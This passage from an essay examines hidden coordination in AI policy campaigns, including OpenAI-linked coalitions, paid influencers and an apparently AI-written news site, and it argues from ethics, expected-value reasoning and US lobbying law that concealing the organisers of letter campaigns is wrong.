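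This is only modest evidence that the charge failed. We can't tell from the 60 signatures how many people Kremer asked, or whether some who refused had read the essay. A legislator could also quietly ignore an email from a suspect group, and a reporter would find no trace of it. Transformer says the criticism appeared mainly on X and in private conversations in Washington, where its effects would be hard to see.

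The group's politics, which were public, may have hurt it more than its connection to CAIS. Some progressives considering joining the Kenilworth protest emailed a local organiser because they feared Humans First was too conservative. Conservative critics became angrier after the rebrand, partly because of the campaign against data centres and partly because of Kremer's role on 6 January.

Exposure had a clearer effect on OpenAI's coalition, which lost two members. The groups it approached work on child safety, and some campaigners in that field were fighting OpenAI over the law the coalition grew out of, so they had a practical reason to refuse its help. A Trump loyalist who wants the government to check AI models has less to lose from learning that a safety non-profit in San Francisco wants the same thing.

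### Paid influencers and an AI reporter

Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest political fund, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums to influence elections. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the super PAC created an offshoot, Build American AI, to run advertisements for federal rather than state regulation.

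Build American AI has also paid for messages that look more personal. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers political influencers, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, quotes Lorenz's report that the aim was to "subtly shift public debate". Unless an influencer labels such a video as paid, viewers will take it for the influencer's own opinion.

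The group also boasts of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. According to Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, it recruited them through extensive paid advertising. Advertising for supporters is not deceptive in itself, and a real list of that size would be valuable. If 3.4% of them wrote to Congress when asked, the rate that People's Vote achieved in Britain, they would send about 34,000 messages. People who clicked on an advertisement probably care less than People's Vote's supporters did, so the number could be much lower.

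Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog that often criticises OpenAI. His main discovery was Acutus, a news site that launched in December 2025, published 94 articles in under four months and named no editors or reporters. In February someone calling himself Michael Chen had emailed PauseAI for a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*. Chen later wrote to Nathan Calvin of Encode, another group that campaigns for AI regulation, and offered only a written interview.

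Chen was almost certainly software. An AI detector classed 69% of the site's articles as wholly AI-written and 28% as partly AI-written. Johnston found better evidence in the site's code, which contained fields for an "AI interviewer" and a button to generate a story. The code also exposed records of an automated review that had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, but Acutus published them anyway.

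The software fooled at least one expert, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, who wrote that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a project by "independent journalists". He could have looked for a staff list, as Johnston did, but few people check up on a reporter who wants to quote them about their own field.

Who paid for Acutus is less certain. The strongest link is through Patrick Hynes, a Republican publicist who shared Acutus articles and was a source in one. His firm lists Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Johnston concludes that OpenAI's super PAC "appears" to fund the site. That is more than these links can establish, since a publicist with many clients could have run the site for any of them. About 15% of the articles were about AI, and others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms and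 Republican candidates.

Leading the Future replied that it did not use the site, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The reply confirms a connection between the site and a vendor working for the super PAC, but not that the super PAC ordered the articles or knew about them. The broadband companies gave a similar account of their contractors after the net neutrality fraud. As of August, Acutus had published nothing new since the exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

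Lorenz and Johnston later linked Build American AI to an X account called "John Doomer", which pretended to be a frightened opponent of AI and posted violent messages. If they are right, the account was a more harmful deception than paying someone to praise the industry, because people linked to the super PAC were blaming that kind of language for attacks on Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had blamed "doomers" for one of the attacks, in which somebody threw a Molotov cocktail.

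### Whether Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI says it has given Leading the Future and Build American AI no money or other support, does not direct the super PAC, and cannot see into its operations. It says Brockman gave his $25 million in a personal capacity. Some of the evidence supports this account. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz also gave $25 million each, together twice as much as Brockman. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI now supports some state AI laws, while Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against regulating AI state by state.

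Other evidence suggests the separation is less complete. Lehane helped set up the super PAC, though he told WIRED in February that he was not involved in its daily decisions. According to Obsolete, the director of Build American AI called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter in June. OpenAI again denied being one.

Congressional offices don't seem to distinguish OpenAI from Leading the Future. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. This is one strategist's impression, but it suggests that a company may not avoid political damage from a campaign by having its president pay for it personally. If offices misidentify the sponsor, OpenAI could also lose goodwill over a position it opposes.

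### Subpoenas and unnamed donors

During these disputes, OpenAI was accusing its critics of hidden backing. It had subpoenaed Encode and several other small groups that opposed its move towards a for-profit structure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the company suspected rich rivals of funding the opposition. Calvin replied that OpenAI had trouble believing in an organisation of people who "actually care about this".

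Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI lawyer who defended the subpoenas as a way to expose conflicts of interest, also signed the filing for the child-safety coalition. She had a fair point that people judging an argument may want to know who paid for it, and that point also applies to the groups that received the coalition's emails.

Another suspected front seems to have been one man's own project. SFist (2026) describes an East Bay resident named Oldham who proposed ballot measures on AI and then dropped them, blaming pressure from OpenAI. OpenAI had looked into who he was. His stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, and his mother had once invested with an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark dispute. Oldham said that he had never intended a serious campaign and only wanted to raise awareness. His stepsister's job was a reason to ask whether Anthropic was involved, but it does not show that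 the company was.

Sacks has made the broadest accusation, claiming that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of effective altruist billionaires, is behind Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025). The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that total includes other political causes and general grant-making. Neither figure measures spending on public campaigns about AI, and people could distrust AI for their own reasons however large that spending was.

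AI safety groups keep some donors secret. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and also funds three political committees, has disclosed only one donor, Anthropic, which gave $20 million. Anthropic barred the use of its money to influence federal elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, at least $5.5 million must therefore have come from donors the group has not named. American law generally allows non-profits of this kind to keep donors private, but a legislator who hears from Public First Action can't tell whether the rest of its money came from worried parents or from shareholders in one of OpenAI's competitors.

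### Whether an AI safety group has hidden a letter campaign

Schachtel, Sacks and OpenAI all had a strong motive to find AI safety groups faking public support, but their public accusations have been about founders and donors. The Dossier, the Washington Examiner, NBC News and Transformer do not document any letter campaign in which an AI safety group deliberately hid its coordination.

That is weak evidence that no such campaign exists, because people investigating these groups mostly looked at their funding rather than their letters. If each hidden campaign had a 10% chance of exposure, the same invented figure as before, five of them would all stay secret 59% of the time.

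The closest known practice, a milder one, is ControlAI's template letter, which doesn't name the group. ControlAI posts the template openly, but OpenAI's name was also on a public document while its coalition's emails left it out. In both cases, anyone could have looked up who was behind the message, but the recipient had no particular reason to do so.

The two cases differ in what the recipient would have found out about the backing. OpenAI's emails named Common Sense Media as the sponsor and asked groups to lend their reputations to a campaign funded by a company with a stake in the law. An official who traced the ControlAI template would hardly be surprised to learn that a group campaigning against superintelligence had written it. ControlAI could still remove the doubt by adding a line to the template saying who wrote it.

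## Whether hiding coordination can be justified

It isn't obvious that ControlAI has a duty to put its name in its template letter, but a clearer case of hiding is easier to judge. Suppose an AI safety group emails 2,000 supporters in one state senator's district, asks them to write to her about a bill, and tells them not to mention the email. Three hundred send sincere letters in their own words and under their own names, and none of the letters contains a false statement. The senator will probably still think that 300 people had the idea of writing on their own.

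### In defence of the group

The group can argue that the senator should judge the letters by their content. A good reason to let the state inspect dangerous AI systems is no worse because a group suggested writing the letter. The U.S. Supreme Court defended anonymous writing in a similar way in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), a ruling on unsigned leaflets. It noted that law professors often grade exams without knowing who wrote them, and that the grades may be more reliable as a result.

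Knowing about the group might even make the senator's judgement worse. Congressional staff seem too ready to believe that groups send form letters without the named senders' consent. If the senator's staff would ignore 300 sincere letters once they knew a group had asked for them, then hiding the group's role prevents a mistake. The Court accepted that an advocate may stay anonymous so that readers "will not prejudge her message simply because they do not like its proponent".

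Some supporters may also need protection. An engineer who thinks her employer's AI models are dangerous might be willing to write to a senator but not to reveal that she belongs to a group campaigning against the company.

The group's opponents also hide some of what they do. A vendor working for the AI industry's super PAC used a news site whose reporter was almost certainly software. If the safety group discloses its campaign and the industry hides one of the same size, the senator will discount only the safety group's letters. She could end up with a more lopsided view of her district than if neither side had disclosed.

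Then there is the possibility of a catastrophe. Say that the campaign raises the chance of the bill passing by 1 in 10,000, and that the bill would lower the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 80.

Both probabilities are invented. But most people would tell a worse lie to save one life, so anyone who finds the probabilities plausible will struggle to explain why a senator's mistaken impression matters more than 80 lives.

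### What the senator loses

The group could have made its argument in one letter, even an anonymous one. It sent the other 299 to show how many people care. A professor can grade an exam without knowing who wrote it, but if she wants to know how many students solved a problem independently, she needs to know whether one of them shared the answer with the others.

The letters show only that the group has 2,000 supporters in the district and that 15% of them will write when asked. That is worth knowing, but it is much less than the senator thinks she has learned. Unprompted letters would have been evidence that people who did not write were also concerned.

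Even if every experienced politician knows about campaigns and allows for them, as the group might reply, she can't tell which letters to discount. She therefore gives less weight to the man writing about his bus route, and the group gains some of the influence he loses. Hidden campaigns can also harm constituents who never write. When researchers gave New Mexico legislators survey results from their own districts, the legislators voted more in line with local opinion. A senator who wants to follow local opinion may follow a hidden campaign by mistake.

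The risk of retaliation is a good reason to withhold a person's name, but it seldom requires hiding the organiser. A letter writer has to give the legislator's office her name and address anyway, or the office won't know that she is a constituent. The group that organised the campaign can say that it asked 2,000 people to write, without naming them. This doesn't work if the group is so small that naming it would identify its members.

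Hiding coordination because the industry hides its own would make the contest between the two campaigns fairer, but it wouldn't help the senator. If each side can secretly produce 300 letters anywhere, she will get 300 for the bill and 300 against it, whatever her constituents think. She also didn't deceive the safety group. Exposing the industry's campaign would be better, although, as the net neutrality comments showed, that can take until long after the vote.

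If the senator found out, other groups would be hurt too. In the experiments on front groups, exposing one reduced people's trust in advocacy groups generally. The senator's staff might begin to doubt a parents' association's letters about school buses. The safety group could correctly say that the parents also benefit from preventing human extinction, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to take the risk.

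### Plans that have to stay secret

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for plans like this in 1795. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) translates it, actions that affect other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the general rule behind an action. The group's maxim is roughly "get people to write, and let the senator think that nobody asked them". If the group announced this, the senator would know that the writers had been asked, and the plan would fail.

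But a plan isn't wrong just because it needs secrecy. A police raid on the mafia would fail if it were announced in advance, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. One way to repair the test is to ask whether people could know about and accept the general rule that allows the secret. For example, everybody can know that the police carry out surprise raids without making the raids fail.

Letter campaigns that hide their coordination do badly on the repaired test. Suppose a rule lets groups hide their part in a campaign when they think the cause is important enough. Nearly every group thinks its cause is, so a senator who knew the rule would discount all her mail, and hiding would gain nobody anything. A narrower rule, that groups need not name members who might suffer for being named, does much better, because the senator could publicize it and still give her letters as much weight as before.

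Passing the test doesn't make a plan right. Kant offered it only as a way to detect injustice, and a powerful actor can sometimes announce an unjust plan because nobody can stop it. TikTok was open about organising calls to Congress, but its notice to users was misleading. Kant also had states and their laws in mind, so his test fits an organised attempt to change the law better than it fits a private citizen's letter.

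He had a higher opinion of plans that need publicity to succeed. Telling the senator how many people the group asked to write is such a plan, because she can't use the figure unless the group reveals it.

Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed with Kant about secrecy. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone, and Sidgwick held that an act might be "conceivably right to do, if it can be done with comparative secrecy", yet wrong to do openly. For example, some lies do good as long as lying stays rare. If everyone learned that such lies were acceptable, people would lie more readily, and the harm would outweigh the good. Sidgwick concluded that utilitarians should keep this doctrine fairly quiet too. The philosopher David Luban calls this position "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

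This is probably the best philosophical defence of the hidden campaign, and it describes the mechanism accurately, since hidden coordination only works while the senator believes it is uncommon. But Sidgwick made the exception because most people are not enlightened utilitarians. If they were, he thought, nobody could justify telling a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to tell it. To use his exception, the safety group has to believe it belongs to an enlightened few. Groups that campaign against abortion or vaccines are also sure lives are at stake, and some of them will believe they are the enlightened few. The safety group may be right about AI and the others wrong, but the senator can't tell from letters whose origins they have all hidden.

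### When hiding pays

The argument about 80 lives is not yet a reason to hide anything, because it compares a hidden campaign with no campaign. The group could also run the campaign openly. Let *g* be what it gains by seeming spontaneous, compared with an open campaign, *L* what it loses if somebody exposes it, and *p* the chance of exposure. On average, hiding pays only if

(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*.

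If *p* is 5%, hiding is worth the risk as long as *L* is less than 19 times *g*. The limit falls to 9 times *g* at 10% and 3 times *g* at 25%.

Suppose an open campaign would achieve nine tenths as much as a hidden one. Hiding then gains 8 expected lives rather than 80. If exposure would turn legislators against this bill or the next one, the lives lost that way count as well. Should that loss come to 160 lives, the expected result of hiding is

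0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 160 = −0.4 lives.

If the danger were a thousand times greater, both the 8 and the 160 would be multiplied by a thousand, and the result would still be negative. Higher stakes can make deceiving a senator look like a small wrong by comparison, but they don't affect whether deceiving her can be expected to do more good than harm.

The value of *p* for a letter campaign is unknown, but it should rise with the number of people who know about the coordination. All 2,000 supporters have an email telling them not to mention the group. If each has a 1 in 40,000 chance of passing it to a journalist or the senator's office, *p* is about 5%, and if the chance is 1 in 10,000, *p* is about 18%. An organiser who wants real letters has to rely on many people to keep the secret, while a forger can work alone, as the temporary worker at Bonner & Associates did.

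A group that hides 20 campaigns, each with an independent 5% risk, will probably see at least one exposed:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

That isn't a reason to stop if each campaign is a good bet and an exposure costs the same whenever it happens. The trouble is that the first exposure can spoil the campaigns that follow. To take an extreme case, say that an open campaign is worth 1, a hidden one is worth 1 + *g*, and exposure makes that campaign and all later ones worthless. For a group planning a single campaign, hiding pays if

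0.95(1 + *g*) > 1,

so *g* has to be only a little over 5%. For a group planning 20, hiding pays if

(1 + *g*)(0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰) > 20.

The powers of 0.95 add up to about 12.2, so each hidden campaign has to be worth about 64% more than an open one. (It is a coincidence that this matches the chance of exposure.)

Exposure rarely does that much damage. Humans First, for example, kept meeting lawmakers after its critics publicised its origins. Still, the calculation shows why hiding coordination may benefit a front group that exists for one vote but not a permanent organisation. ControlAI has more to lose than most, because its briefings seem to win over far more lawmakers than its emails do. Hiding the coordination could at best make the emails more effective, while exposure would put the briefings at risk.

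The value of *g* could also be close to zero. No experiment has tested whether a campaign loses votes by naming its organiser.

So far this counts only what the group and its cause stand to gain or lose. To judge whether hiding is right, the group should also count the trust that other organisations lose on exposure (*E*) and the harm of misleading the legislator, which happens even if nobody finds out (*H*):

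(1 − *p*)*g* > *p*(*L* + *E*) + *H*.

It would be hard to put numbers on *E* or *H*, but both make hiding harder to justify.

### Groups that want AI companies to be open

AI safety groups want AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models and to let outsiders test those models. A company that wanted to hide a worrying test result could say that the public would misunderstand it, that rivals hide theirs, and that the world will be safer if the company wins the race. Safety groups rightly reject these excuses. But a safety group that hid its coordination of a letter campaign would be relying on much the same ones. It would be claiming that staff would misread a label disclosing the coordination, that the industry hides its own campaigns, and that too much depends on the outcome.

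Hiding a flaw in an AI model is more serious than hiding a mailing list, because the flaw could kill people, while the hidden list misleads a senator about her district. A group could reasonably argue that the duty to disclose grows with the power to do harm. A secretive group's hypocrisy also doesn't weaken its case for outside testing.

Even so, because safety groups demand openness from AI companies, they have more reason than, say, a dairy association to be open about their own campaigns. They are asking the state to restrain an industry partly because people with good intentions and a lot at stake can't be trusted to decide for themselves what others need to know, and that reasoning applies to the groups too. Legislators also can't check most claims about how an AI model behaves, so they have to rely on the people who brief them. If they learn that a group misled them about where some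 letters came from, they will have less reason to believe what it says about the models.

### Silence, disguise and lies

A campaign can hide the source of its text, its organiser, its sponsor, or the fact that a named sender never agreed to take part. How bad this is depends partly on how the organiser hides it. An organiser who leaves a name out is staying silent, but one who tells supporters not to mention the group, or spreads their letters over several weeks so that nobody notices a pattern, is disguising the campaign. If an aide asks and the organiser says no group was involved, that is a lie.

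Not mentioning that a campaign supplied the text is the least serious form of concealment, because a sender who agrees with the letter is still giving her real opinion. Letters to newspapers are an exception, since readers will assume the signer wrote them.

Leaving out the organiser's role matters more as the number of letters grows. A woman who writes to her senator after reading a charity's email has no duty to explain what prompted her. But a charity that prompts 300 such letters knows how many there are and how they will look together, so the duty to disclose the coordination falls mainly on the organiser. It could put its name in the template or send the senator's office a note with the number of people it asked to write.

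Hiding a sponsor is usually worse than hiding an organiser, because it can deceive the senders as well as the recipients. The child-safety groups that joined OpenAI's coalition without knowing who was paying couldn't decide whether to help the company. If a donor risks retaliation, the group can say that it has a donor it won't name. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted a New York judge's remark that readers of an anonymous leaflet "can see it is anonymous" and can judge it accordingly. Recipients can judge a letter with an unnamed donor in the same way, but only if they know that there is a donor.

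None of the arguments for hiding coordination justifies forging a letter in someone else's name. A forged letter exposes the person named in it to retaliation for an opinion she may not hold, so it can't be defended as a way to protect people from retaliation. It also uses her name without her permission, which would be wrong even if the senator ignored the letter.

Lying about coordination when asked is wrong for all four, because it takes away the office's chance to find out, which silence leaves open. It also makes the supporter do the lying, since she is the one who gets the phone call. If she is worried about her job, she can decline to answer. A lie might be justified in some conceivable cases, such as when an official plans to punish everyone on a group's mailing list, but not when an aide is just checking the mail.

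The group with 300 letters asked its supporters to hide its role in a campaign that relied on numbers for its influence. That was wrong, though far less so than forging the letters. ControlAI's unsigned template is much less serious, because ControlAI publishes it openly and doesn't ask anyone to hide its source.

### What American law requires

The Supreme Court considered a hidden letter campaign in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). Prosecutors said the defendants, who included Georgia's commissioner of agriculture and a Texas company called the National Farm Committee, had failed to make the disclosures that a 1946 law required of lobbyists. The alleged lobbying, which aimed to raise farm prices, included paying for a campaign to get people to write to Congress.

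The Court upheld the law's disclosure rules by five votes to three. It read them narrowly, as covering only direct communication with members of Congress, but it counted "an artificially stimulated letter campaign" as direct. The Court reasoned that members can't investigate all the pressures on them, and that without disclosure, special interests might drown out the public "while masquerading as proponents of the public weal". Congress wanted to know only "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much", and the law didn't ban any letters.

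Justice William Douglas dissented because he thought the law was too vague to give people fair warning. But even he did not deny that Congress could require people who claimed to speak for the public to reveal whom they were working for.

The leaflet case came four decades later. Ohio fined a Mrs McIntyre $100 for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. She had carried on after learning that state law required a name and address, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). After she died, her executor took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled in her favour. The Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent", and cited the Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the shared name "Publius". An astroturf campaign does the reverse, since one organiser uses many names. Mrs McIntyre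 came slightly closer to that when she signed a leaflet "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", but the Court treated her as an individual acting independently.

The two rulings are compatible. In the leaflet case, the Court said that secret lobbying of elected representatives may look corrupt, and that having to report what you spent is less intrusive than having to put your name on your own political writing. So Congress could probably make the safety group report the cost of its campaign, but it would have much more trouble forcing the 300 supporters to name the group in their letters.

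Congress has chosen not to require organisations to report grassroots lobbying. The Congressional Research Service's *Grassroots Lobbying* (2008) explains that under the 1995 law governing federal lobbying, an organisation that does only grassroots lobbying need not register, however much it spends. The law firm Wiley's *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025) confirms that the law still doesn't regulate grassroots lobbying.

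In January 2007, the Senate voted 55 to 43 to remove part of a lobbying reform bill that would have made firms disclose large payments from clients for generating letters and calls. The ACLU's *Support Bennett Amendment S.A. 20 to S.1* had urged the removal, arguing that the reporting rules would deter protected speech and reach even small state groups. According to the Center for Effective Government, OMB Watch opposed the removal because it wanted the public to know whose interests speakers represent. The ACLU's worry about small groups was somewhat overstated, since by the Congressional Research Service's reading, a group that only rallied people on its own behalf, using its own staff and volunteers, would not have had to register.

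States vary widely. The table draws on Wiley's summary, the Idaho Secretary of State's *Lobbyist Information*, and the compliance services MultiState and LobbyComply.

| Place | Rule on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|
| New York | A group that spends more than $5,000 may have to register and report |
| California | Groups that do no other lobbying must report certain spending over $5,000 |
| Idaho | Spending of $100 or more must be reported within 48 hours, and messages to the public need a "Paid for by" line |
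| Pennsylvania | Messages urging the public to act must name whoever made or financed them |
| Baltimore | Groups must register and report once they spend more than $1,000 |
| Alabama, Oklahoma and Utah | Groups that do no other lobbying need not register |

Courts have mostly upheld state rules like these. In 1985 a federal appeals court applied Minnesota's rules to the National Rifle Association, which had written to about 54,000 members in the state asking them to contact their legislators. In a 1996 Florida case, another appeals court said that the need for disclosure may be stronger when pressure is indirect, because indirect pressure is harder to identify. A group can still win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that disclosure would bring threats, harassment or reprisals. This exemption is close to the narrow rule that did well on Kant's test.

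The question is still open. In a March brief on registration rules in Texas, the Institute for Free Speech (2025) argued that the 1954 ruling had overturned a tradition of anonymous advocacy and that a new ruling was overdue.

A group could obey even the stricter state rules and still leave the senator with the wrong impression. Reports go to a public register, which she has no reason to search unless she already suspects a campaign. Idaho's "Paid for by" line goes on the organiser's texts and advertisements, so supporters see it, but they can write to her without mentioning the organiser.

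### The public relations code

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) sets a stricter standard than federal law. Under the code in its *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, members must "reveal the sponsors" of the causes they represent. Its examples of misconduct include running letter-writing campaigns to legislators for undisclosed interest groups and paying people to pose as volunteers at public hearings. The code doesn't require members to tell a legislator who drafted a letter, so it too treats a hidden sponsor as worse than borrowed text.

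The code makes no exception for good causes. PRSA's *Engaging in the Use of Deceptive Practices While Representing Front Groups* (2004) says that working for a front group with a hidden sponsor is malpractice even when it is legal. Its hypothetical examples include business coalitions posing as environmentalists, but also a group that wants a higher minimum wage and one that wants gun control.

PRSA's code is weakly enforced. The organization says it has eliminated the emphasis on enforcement, though it can still expel a member after a court conviction or government sanction. Consultants who aren't members can ignore the code altogether. An AI safety group that hires a firm to find letter writers could enforce the disclosure rule itself by putting it in the contract and refusing to pay if the firm breaks it.
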